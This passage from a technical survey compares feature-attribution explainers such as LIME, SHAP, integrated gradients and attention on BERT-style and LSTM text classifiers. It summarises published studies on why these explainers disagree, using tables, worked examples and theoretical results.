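The premise also depends on a lemma having much the same effect wherever it occurs. BERT represents a word differently in different contexts, so "justice" may count towards fairness in one tweet and against it in another. If two explainers both give it 0.4 in the first tweet and −0.4 in the second, they agree on each tweet, but both averages are 0 and any difference between their pooled scores comes from error. Over many lemmas like this, the pooled correlation could be close to zero even though the explainers agree on almost every text. Conversely, if one explainer gives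 a lemma 0.6 and 0.2 in two tweets and the other gives it 0.2 and 0.6, their averages are equal although they disagree about both tweets.

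## Sentence-by-sentence comparisons: full rankings, top words and phrases

Most researchers compare explainers one text at a time. Pooling scores over a dataset can make a lemma's positive and negative scores cancel out. In the first comparisons, researchers ranked all the words of a text and found very low correlations between many explainers. Later comparisons covered only the highest-scoring words or the phrases that contain them. Some pairs of explainers agree much better on these measures, although chance accounts for part of the improvement.

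### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested attention weights by their correlation with other explainers, arguing that weights that faithfully explain a model should rank words much as other explainers do. As Neely and colleagues describe the experiment, Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), an older kind of network than BERT. An LSTM reads a text in order and updates a running summary after each word, and a BiLSTM combines two LSTMs that read in opposite directions. An attention layer then gives each word a weight. They compared the ranking by weight with the rankings from gradient × input and leave-one-out, found only weak Kendall correlations, and concluded that attention is not explanation.

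Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can be an explanation, depending on the definition of explanation, for example whether it requires faithfulness or only plausibility.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper also introduced a simple way to check whether a model needs attention, which is to make all the attention weights equal and see how accuracy changes. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran this check on five datasets in *Order in the Court*, an early workshop version of their study. For a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. For DistilBERT, it fell from 77.9% to 59.9% on one dataset and by 1 to 10 points on the others. A BiLSTM that does about as well without attention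 is a poor choice for testing whether attention explains predictions, since a weak correlation may only show that this model makes little use of its attention weights.

Other researchers nevertheless adopted the correlation test. Neely and colleagues cite Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who trained a BiLSTM to keep its internal representations of different words from all pointing in similar directions. This raised the correlation between attention and integrated gradients, which Mohankumar and colleagues presented as evidence of more faithful attention. Meister and colleagues (2021) found that concentrating attention on fewer words lowered its correlation with other explainers. Both studies evaluate attention by its correlation with other explainers, which makes sense only if those explainers agree with each other.

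### Six explainers on five datasets

Neely and colleagues compared attention, LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with one another. Two of their five datasets contain film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has single sentences, and IMDb has longer reviews of up to 240 tokens. The other three contain pairs of texts. In SNLI and MNLI, the task is natural language inference: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the Quora dataset, the model decides whether two questions are duplicates.

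For each dataset, they trained three copies of DistilBERT and three of a BiLSTM from different random starting points, then explained each copy's predictions on 500 test texts. Attention scores came from attention rollout for DistilBERT and from the raw weights for the BiLSTM. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau for some of the pairs.

| Explainers | Model | SST-2 | IMDb | SNLI | MNLI | Quora |
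|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | DistilBERT | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | BiLSTM | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | BiLSTM | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | DistilBERT | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
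| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | BiLSTM | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | DistilBERT | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | BiLSTM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Attention and LIME | DistilBERT | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Attention and LIME | BiLSTM | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.11 means two explainers put 55% of all word pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A tau of 0.65 means they put about 83% in the same order. LIME and integrated gradients therefore gave almost unrelated rankings of the words in IMDb reviews for DistilBERT, but fairly similar ones for the BiLSTM.

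On DistilBERT, only closely related explainers had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6: integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP hardly correlated, although both approximate Shapley values. Switching between them changes the ranking almost completely, so "SHAP scores" for DistilBERT are ambiguous unless the variant is named.

Neely and colleagues also calculated averages that leave out the two closely related pairs. The five explainers other than attention had an average tau of 0.43 with each other on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Attention had an average tau of 0.18 with them on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, attention correlated slightly better with the other explainers than they did with each other, so rejecting attention for its low correlations would mean rejecting all of them.

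For the BiLSTM, agreement also varied with the kind of task: the average tau over all explainers, including attention, was 0.42 for single texts and 0.23 for pairs of texts. DistilBERT showed no clear difference, since its correlations were low for both.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT don't use random sampling, yet their correlation on SST-2 was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain the difference between the models, and something about DistilBERT itself must make the explanation methods disagree.

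### Similar heatmaps with a tau of 0.01

Explainers can highlight roughly the same words even when the tau between their rankings is near zero. Neely and colleagues show heatmaps of one SST-2 sentence where this happens. All the explainers except integrated gradients mark "technically" as important, for example. Yet the average tau over all pairs of explainers is only 0.01, because they rank the remaining words differently.

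For another pair, from MNLI, "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help", different explainers highlight visibly different words, and the average tau is 0.05. This is almost the same as in the first example, although a reader would find the explanations in that example similar.

Two examples can't show how often low correlations come from unimportant words. Neely and colleagues got similar results with Pearson correlation, which is some evidence that these words aren't the whole explanation. Pearson correlation depends mainly on the largest scores, so it should have been clearly higher if explainers agreed about the few words with large scores and differed only about the rest.

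Jain and Wallace suggested that comparing only the top words would reduce noise. Neely and colleagues object that there is no systematic way to choose how many words to compare across models and datasets. A short list can leave out important words, while a long one increases chance agreement.

### What data scientists mean by disagreement

How much the lower ranks matter in practice depends on what people do with explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and finance, all of whom used explainers in their daily work. Twenty-two (88%) said they almost always use several explainers for the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen explainers disagree. Krishna and colleagues recruited them through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so data scientists in general may see disagreement less often.

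The interviewees described disagreement in four main ways:

| What differs between two explanations | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 (84%) |
| Whether a top feature counts for or against the prediction | 19 (76%) |
| The order of the top features | 18 (72%) |
| The relative order of particular features of interest | 16 (64%) |

The interviewees typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. One described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against the refusal. Another often checks whether salary matters more than credit score. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that scores from different explainers are not directly comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

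Krishna and colleagues based their measures, including top-k agreement and its stricter versions, on these answers.

### The top words in news stories

They then applied the measures to an LSTM that classifies news texts as world, sports, business, or science and technology with about 91% accuracy. They explained its predictions for 7,600 test texts with LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. For the top words, they used k = 11, about a quarter of the average text length.

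Rank agreement and signed rank agreement had the lowest values, below 0.1 for most pairs. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words, but rank agreement is a very strict measure. For example, if two explainers have the same 11 top words in the same order, except that one puts the other's 11th word first, every other word moves down one place and the rank agreement is 0.

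Top-k agreement better shows how many highlighted words the explainers share. It was 0.61 for the gradient and gradient × input, among the better results, which means they shared about 7 of their top 11 words. If the texts have about 44 words, as the choice of k implies, two random lists of 11 would share 25%, or between 2 and 3 words.

Gradient methods generally agreed better with each other than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. The average Spearman correlation with the other explainers was 0.27 for LIME and 0.11 for Kernel SHAP. Random sampling probably contributed little to this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues had found that increasing the number of masked copies beyond 500 did not significantly change the scores.

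The pattern was different for data in tables. On a dataset about criminal defendants, the gradient and gradient × input consistently disagreed, while gradient × input and integrated gradients agreed strongly. Two explainers that agree on one kind of data therefore may not agree on another. Krishna and colleagues also found that explanations of a neural network disagreed at least as much as explanations of logistic regression, a simpler linear model. This fits the difference between DistilBERT and the BiLSTM, although the tables and the text classifiers differ in many other ways.

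### The same review explained for four models

Lai and colleagues compared top words across models as well as explainers. They used BERT, an LSTM with attention, and two older types of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) gives each word a fixed weight, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. Each model has a built-in measure of word importance, such as the SVM's weights, a word's usefulness in the trees, or attention. They compared these built-in scores with LIME and SHAP on Yelp restaurant reviews, film reviews, and genuine and fake hotel reviews.

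One Yelp review praises a restaurant's chicken burritos. Lai and colleagues list its ten most important words according to the built-in scores and according to LIME. The number of words that appear in both lists differs greatly between models:

| Model | Built-in score | Top-10 words shared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Usefulness in the decision trees | 9 |
| SVM | Weight of the word | 5 |
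| LSTM | Attention | 5 |
| BERT | Attention in the last layer | 1 |

For BERT, the attention and LIME lists share only the word "enough". The attention list also contains "ingredients", "quick" and a full stop, while the LIME list contains "fresh", "hot" and "favorite". This is a single review, but it shows that the two methods can disagree even about the top-ranked words.

To compare lists of important words over whole datasets, Lai and colleagues divided the number of words two lists shared by the number of distinct words in both lists combined. The important words for BERT and the LSTM were quite different from those for the SVM and XGBoost. Different models may really use different words, so this doesn't show that the explainers failed.

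LIME and SHAP made the models look more alike than the built-in scores did. In the burrito review, BERT and the SVM share one top-10 word when ranked by built-in score and three when ranked by LIME. LIME may have found real similarities that attention doesn't show, or it may tend to favour certain words whatever the model. The overlap between the lists isn't enough to tell which.

Lai and colleagues found no more agreement on very short lists, even lists of one word, although they had expected different methods to at least identify the same most important word. Chance agreement is lower for shorter lists, so constant similarity can still mean that agreement on the top words is further above chance. They also found that longer texts had less similar lists, and that two models did not always have more similar lists when they predicted the same label.

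### A different number of words for each sentence

A fixed number of top words suits some sentences better than others. If three words have high scores and the rest are close to zero, a top-5 list includes two words that hardly matter. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) instead uses the scores to set the number. It selects a word if it scores higher than the words immediately before and after it and higher than the sentence average.

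Suppose the scores for a sentence are:

| Two | dogs | run | across | a | muddy | field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The average is 0.17. A fixed top-2 list would contain the adjacent words "dogs" and "run". The new rule selects "dogs" and "muddy", because "run" has a higher-scoring neighbour. The rule treats neighbouring high scores as one signal and keeps only the highest-scoring word.

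Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that explain the correct label. They trained ten copies of DistilBERT and used the one whose explanations differed least from the others'. They compared LIME, Partition SHAP, the gradient and integrated gradients, plus versions of the last two multiplied by the input. Their plain version of integrated gradients seems to omit the multiplication in the standard definition, so the multiplied version is closer to what other studies call integrated gradients.

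Their measure of agreement works differently from top-k agreement. For two explainers that each select k words, with o words in common, it is

agreement@k = k/(2k − o)

If each selects four words and they share two, the result is 4/6 = 0.67. If they share all four, it is 1. If they share none, it is 4/8 = 0.5, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that half the words are the same.

When the number of words was fixed, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed best, especially for short lists. Pairs that included plain integrated gradients or gradient × input agreed least. This is almost the reverse of what Krishna and colleagues found for news texts, where the gradient methods agreed better. It also differs from the pooled results for tweets, in which LIME and SHAP did not correlate.

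Choosing the number of words separately for each sentence increased agreement mainly for plain integrated gradients and gradient × input. A follow-up study, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), found only a small increase over a fixed list of four words, at most 0.02 for any pair, and no increase over lists of more than five words.

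Even the small increase may be partly due to longer lists, which overlap more by chance. The rule selected an average of 7.3 words for plain integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. The title's claim that the rule "consolidates" disagreement is therefore too strong for these results.

### Nouns, articles and full stops

The 2024 study looks at which types of words the explainers select. It uses the same DistilBERT model and six explainers, and starts with each explainer's top four words per text, because people had highlighted four on average. In one example, about shipyard workers unloading ships, no two explainers have the same top four, and 12 of the 13 tokens are in at least one explainer's top four.

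Kamp and colleagues found that the explainers fall into two groups. LIME, Partition SHAP and the gradient select similar types of words to people. Plain integrated gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients × input select a different mix, and about 10% of their top words are punctuation marks. They compared each explainer in the first group, and the human highlights, with each explainer in the second on stop words (very common words such as "the"), punctuation and parts of speech. They found significant differences in 25 of these 36 comparisons and none within groups. Integrated gradients × input accounted for more than half of the 11 comparisons without a significant difference, so it lies somewhere between the two groups.

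DistilBERT probably did not rely on the punctuation. Almost every text in the dataset consists of two sentences that both end with a full stop, so a full stop gives no information about the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some explainers may find the right part of a sentence without identifying the exact word.

Short noun phrases show the difference most clearly. In 1,951 of 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", that several explainers had marked as important, the gradient selected the noun. In 899 of these, gradient × input selected the determiner. A comparison of single words counts such cases as disagreements, although both explainers chose a word from the same phrase.

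### Do explainers agree on phrases?

Kamp and colleagues therefore divided each text into phrases with a program that finds noun phrases, verb phrases and similar units. The texts averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases. A phrase counted as selected if an explainer selected at least one of its words. With their rule for choosing the number of words, average agreement between explainers rose from 0.61 for single words to 0.69 for phrases.

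Some of this increase arises because two explainers are more likely to select the same unit by chance when there are fewer units. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement by comparing random selections, which gave 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases. Agreement exceeded these estimates by more for phrases (0.12) than for words (0.07).

But those random selections use four words per text, while the rule usually selects more. For a better baseline, Kamp and colleagues also shuffled each explainer's scores within a text and applied the same rule to the results. The next table uses the average of these baselines over the six explainers. The last column converts agreement to the approximate share of selected units that two lists have in common.

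| Comparison | Agreement | Approximate overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Words, two explainers | 0.61 | 36% |
| Words, explainer and its shuffled scores | 0.58 | 27% |
| Phrases, two explainers | 0.69 | 55% |
| Phrases, explainer and its shuffled scores | 0.66 | 48% |

The explainers share more phrases than words, but on average their agreement is about 0.03 above chance for both.

Agreement varied widely between pairs of explainers, which the averages don't show. LIME and Partition SHAP had an agreement of 0.78 for words and 0.82 for phrases, far above their baselines. Plain integrated gradients did not agree with any other explainer more than with its own shuffled scores. Agreement for gradient × input was at best slightly above its baseline.

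Kamp and colleagues call these two explainers unreliable, but their results also show that the selection rule caused part of the problem. When they averaged only the positive scores, the rule selected between 3.3 and 4.6 words on average, and all six explainers agreed with the others more than with their shuffled scores. The original rule presumably selected many weak words from explainers with negative scores, because negative scores lower the average a word must exceed.

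Agreement on phrases is also less useful for some tasks. If one explainer highlights "unfulfilling" and another highlights "drama" in "an unfulfilling drama", they agree perfectly on the phrase. But for a sentiment classifier, the two explanations are very different, because one attributes the prediction to a negative word and the other to a neutral one. Kamp and colleagues similarly point out that the choice between a noun and its modifier may not matter much in natural language inference but can make a big difference in other tasks.

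### Agreement with the words people highlighted

Kamp and colleagues (2023) used e-SNLI texts in which at least three annotators had highlighted words. They scored each word by the share of annotators who chose it, then compared the highest-scoring words with each explainer's top words. When the number of top words was fixed, LIME and Partition SHAP matched the human highlights best, followed by the gradient. Plain integrated gradients and gradient × input did worse. Choosing the number of words separately for each sentence reduced these differences.

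The explainers that agreed best with people thus also agreed best with each other. Kamp and colleagues connect this with the explainers' preference for similar types of words. If people and LIME both tend to select nouns, LIME's selections will overlap more with people's than those of an explainer that often selects determiners and full stops, regardless of which nouns the model used.

Comparing phrases instead of words barely changed the agreement with people. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreement may be about which part of the sentence matters, rather than which word within a phrase.

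The annotators explained the correct label, while the explainers explained the model's prediction. These differed for some texts, since the model had an F1 of 0.89. Even when the model was right, it may have used words that no person would choose. Kamp and colleagues also warn against applying their ranking of explainers to other tasks, citing two earlier comparisons with opposite results. Attanasio and colleagues (2022) found that perturbation methods match human preferences better than gradient methods, and Atanasova and colleagues (2020) found the reverse.

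### How data scientists choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations, using another group of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Participants saw pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts whether COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts, would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. The network uses only seven features, such as age and number of previous crimes, which makes this a much simpler case than a text.

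In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues selected the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often explanations conflict in practice. They write in the main text that they chose pairs with high disagreement, but in the appendix that they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair.

When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", which they did 38% of the time. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and gradient × input in only 7%. Their reasons included:

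- a general preference for one method because of its theory, stability or more recent publication (33%)
- a better match with their intuition (32%)
- the belief that LIME and SHAP are better for data in tables (23%).

Only the match with intuition depends on the explanation itself, and it concerns plausibility, not faithfulness.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolve such conflicts in their own work. They report that 86% used improvised rules or didn't know what to do, but this figure comes from only the 14 people who said they met disagreements. Seven of them used rules of thumb, such as choosing their favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

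### Can agreement show which explainer is right?

One answer is to trust the explainers that agree with most of the others. Kamp and colleagues cautiously defend this by comparing it with replication in science, where a finding is more likely to be correct if researchers reach it by different means. An explainer that disagrees with all the others could be the only faithful one, but they think the majority is more likely to be right. They therefore suspect that plain integrated gradients and gradient × input are among the less faithful explainers in their study.

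The argument depends on the explainers being independent, and many aren't. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree because they do similar calculations, and LIME and Partition SHAP both remove words from the text. If a researcher adds three variants of the same method, the majority can change without any new evidence about the model. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a representative set of explainers is difficult.

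A majority vote would also favour different explainers in different studies. The gradient methods agreed best with each other in Krishna and colleagues' experiment with news texts, while LIME and Partition SHAP agreed best in the experiments with natural language inference. Both results could be correct if different explainers work better for different models, but we can't tell from agreement alone.

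Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of quality. They object mainly that it assumes a single ideal ranking, when several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, for example, there may be no fact about which word is more important. Two explainers that rank those words in opposite orders would then both be right, but the test would count a disagreement. A ranking also describes only a small part of what a model does, so two different rankings may each describe a different part correctly.

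This objection is convincing for words that work together, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. If one explainer ranks a word first in importance to the prediction and another ranks it last, both rankings can be correct only if the explainers' scores measure different things.

In the 2021 version of their study, Neely and colleagues recommended tests designed to measure the quality of explanations directly. In the 2022 version, they instead recommended trying several explainers and asking people whether the results match their intuition for the task, along with such tests if necessary. But a match with intuition suggests only that an explanation is plausible. They also proposed building artificial datasets in which only one ranking of the words is correct, so that researchers could compare each explainer's ranking with a known answer.

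## Why explainers give different answers for the same prediction

Two explainers can disagree about a prediction even when both calculate their scores exactly. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb", plus 0.3 if it contains "fun", so a review with all three words gets 1.3. Leave-one-out scores each word by how much the output drops when that word is removed. "Great" and "superb" each score 0, because removing either one leaves the output at 1.3, and "fun" scores 0.3. Shapley values average the amount each word adds over every order in which the words could be added. "Great" and "superb" each get 0.5, because whichever is added first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, and "fun" again gets 0.3.

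Leave-one-out ranks "fun" as the most important word, while Shapley values rank it as the least important. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.67, because two of the three word pairs are in opposite order and the third is tied. Both calculations are correct and deterministic.

The difference becomes clearer if we use the scores to predict the output for masked copies of the review, by subtracting the scores of the missing words from 1.3:

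| Words removed | Model's output | Leave-one-out prediction | Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| "fun" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "great" | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| "superb" | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| "great" and "superb" | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| all three | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out scores are right for every copy that keeps "great" or "superb", while the Shapley values are right for copies that keep both words or neither. No list of three scores can be right for every copy, because removing either word alone doesn't change the output but removing both lowers it by 1.

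### LIME's ranking depends on its weighting

LIME can produce either ranking. In a simplified version, the program fits a linear model to all eight copies of the review and multiplies a copy's weight by r for every word removed. With r = 1 all copies count equally, and a smaller r concentrates the fit on copies close to the original. "Great" and "superb" then each get a score of r/(1 + r), while "fun" always gets 0.3:

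| r | "great" | "superb" | "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The scores start at the Shapley values and approach those of leave-one-out. The ranking reverses when r falls below 0.43.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the standard LIME program samples copies differently. It is equally likely to remove any number of words, from one to all of them, so a third of the copies of a three-word review are empty. With equal weights and very many copies, the scores become 0.67 for "great" and "superb" and 0.47 for "fun". The score for "fun" is higher than the 0.3 it adds because "great" or "superb" is present in two thirds of the copies that contain "fun" but in only half of the others, so the linear model includes part of their effect in the score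 for "fun". At the program's default weighting, "great" and "superb" score about 0.41 each and "fun" ranks first with about 0.48.

The width of the weighting, called the bandwidth, can change the sign of a score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

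### Linear models of different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that many explainers do the same thing as LIME under different settings. Each one fits a linear model g to the classifier f around the input x:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random change to the input, Z is the neighbourhood, meaning the distribution of those changes, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly g matches f after a change. The weights of g* are the scores. Han and colleagues prove that eight explainers fit this description. Seven of them have already appeared in the comparisons of text classifiers:

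| Explainer | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Removes features; small changes count most | Output |
| Kernel SHAP | Removes features; very small and very large changes count most | Output |
| Leave-one-out | Removes one feature | Drop in output |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slope |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to nothing | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slope |
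| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by a number just below 1 | Slope |

The eighth is C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise instead of removing features.

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns an explanation's error outside the chosen neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest maximum error over all inputs that any linear model can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least d. For the review with "great", "superb" and "fun", d is 0.25 if we measure absolute error over the eight copies.

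The proof constructs a neighbourhood containing the input where the explanation fits worst, so the theorem doesn't show whether an explainer does badly in any neighbourhood that a user cares about. In practice, the theorem implies that "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone says which changes to the text matter.

If the classifier is linear, d is 0 and, by the theorem, one explanation can fit everywhere. Explainers can still disagree because their scores have different units. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the point x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 1, the gradient gives scores of 2 and 1, while gradient × input gives 0.2 and 1, which reverses the ranking. Han and colleagues show that the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover a linear model's weights, while the other five methods recover the weights multiplied by the input.

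Tests of the theory used two tabular datasets, one about life expectancy and one about credit applications. On a small neural network trained on the life expectancy data, LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient × input gave similar scores, as their common units would suggest. But LIME and integrated gradients scores hardly correlated on DistilBERT, so sharing units is not enough for agreement when the model is strongly non-linear and the methods use different neighbourhoods.

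Han and colleagues recommend an explainer that adds noise for continuous inputs, and one that removes features for inputs that are either present or absent. Text can be treated as either, since a model processes words as continuous embeddings but a person thinks of them as present or absent. Han and colleagues find none of the eight explainers suitable for general discrete inputs, such as when a word can be replaced with any of thousands of others.

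DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit this framework. Their scores depend on how a network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

None of these eight explainers uses attention weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares attention with gradients and LIME by deriving formulas for a small classifier that has a single attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output layer.

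With one head, the output is a weighted average:

f = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

The attention weight of token t is aₜ, and cₜ is what the output would be if token t got all the attention. A positive output means a positive review. Lopardo and colleagues derive an exact gradient and an approximation for LIME, which for one head reduce to:

- attention: aₜ
- gradient × input: aₜcₜ + aₜ(cₜ − f)sₜ
- LIME: about 1.5 × (aₜcₜ − aᵤcᵤ)

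Here sₜ is the raw score that the model converts into the attention weight. LIME replaces a removed word with the unknown-word token, u, so aᵤ and cᵤ are that token's attention weight and contribution in the removed word's position.

The product aₜcₜ appears in both post-hoc formulas but not in the attention score. An invented example shows how much this matters. Take three words from a long review with an output of −0.5, and suppose that the unknown-word token contributes nothing:

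| Word | a | c | s | Attention | Gradient × input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| questionable | 0.03 | −2 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.082 | −0.090 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

Attention, LIME and gradient × input each rank the words differently by magnitude. Attention ranks "popular" first, although the word adds nothing to the sum. LIME gives it 0 for that reason. Gradient × input gives it a positive score because a higher raw score for "popular" would draw attention away from the negative words and raise the output.

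A real prediction in the paper shows a similar pattern. Attention ranks "popular" first, unlike all the other explainers, and only LIME and gradient × input mark "questionable" as negative.

In this small model, the gradient is roughly proportional to the attention weight. Lopardo and colleagues suggest this partly explains why the two sometimes correlate, but warn that it may not hold for deeper models. The LIME formula also assumes a long text without repeated words, many masked copies and a wide bandwidth, although it closely matched the program's scores for a 99-token review with repeated words. The model lacks BERT's skip connections and extra non-linear steps. Because it has only one layer, each attention weight still belongs to one word, unlike in a deep model.

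Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights alone. The formulas support this because attention weights don't reflect what the model does with a token after weighting it. The formulas don't show whether LIME or gradient × input is better.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what a user can learn from one feature's score. Their theorems cover explainers that are both complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

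The theorems also make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that interests the user.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough.

Under these assumptions, an input can have any combination of score and local effect on the output, depending on the model. For example, suppose two models each have a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls by 2 per unit, reaching 1 at x = 1. Every complete explainer gives x a score of 1 in both models, because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Yet increasing x from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B.

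The main theorem turns this into a statement about tests. Suppose a user looks at the score and decides whether the model behaves in one way or another near the input, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that behave in the first way, and sensitivity is the same for the second way. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin instead of using the score also gives a total of 1. The result is a worst case over all models in the class, so the scores may still be useful for some of them. But the problem isn't limited to rare constructions. For random models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues give conditions under which the score and the slope have different signs 25% to 50% of the time.

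The plain gradient is better for the narrow question of whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. It always shows this, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

In experiments with neural networks on tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing when used to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

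These theorems don't compare explainers, although Sarpong and Commey summarise them as proof that disagreement between explainers is unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues construct models for which every complete and linear explainer gives the feature the same score. SHAP and integrated gradients would therefore agree about the feature, but the user would still learn nothing about how the model behaves near the input.

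The theorems apply less directly to text than to tables, because asking what would happen if a value were slightly higher makes sense for a salary but not for a word. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which excludes a word that can only be present or absent. For questions about removing a word, their practical advice is more useful than the theorems. They recommend defining the question, then running the model on the changed inputs and looking at the answer.

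Other impossibility results have different premises. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that local explanations provide no definite information about a model unless we also assume that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable for nearby inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its core proof needs only the Rashomon property, which broadly means that equally good models can rely on different features. This could explain why explanations change from one trained model to another, but not why two explainers disagree about the same model.

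*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also attributes the problem to correlated features. It argues that even for very simple functions, one group of correlated features is enough to make scoring each feature separately fail, and it proposes scoring groups instead. If "great" and "superb" in the review at the start count as one feature, leave-one-out and the Shapley values agree, giving the pair 1 and "fun" 0.3. However, neither method then scores "great" and "superb" separately.

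### When a disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between explainers is informative only if they share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. The value function defines the model's output when some words are missing, the path is the route from the baseline to the input, and the perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the input count. If explainers don't share these, they compute different quantities, so we have no reason to expect the same scores.

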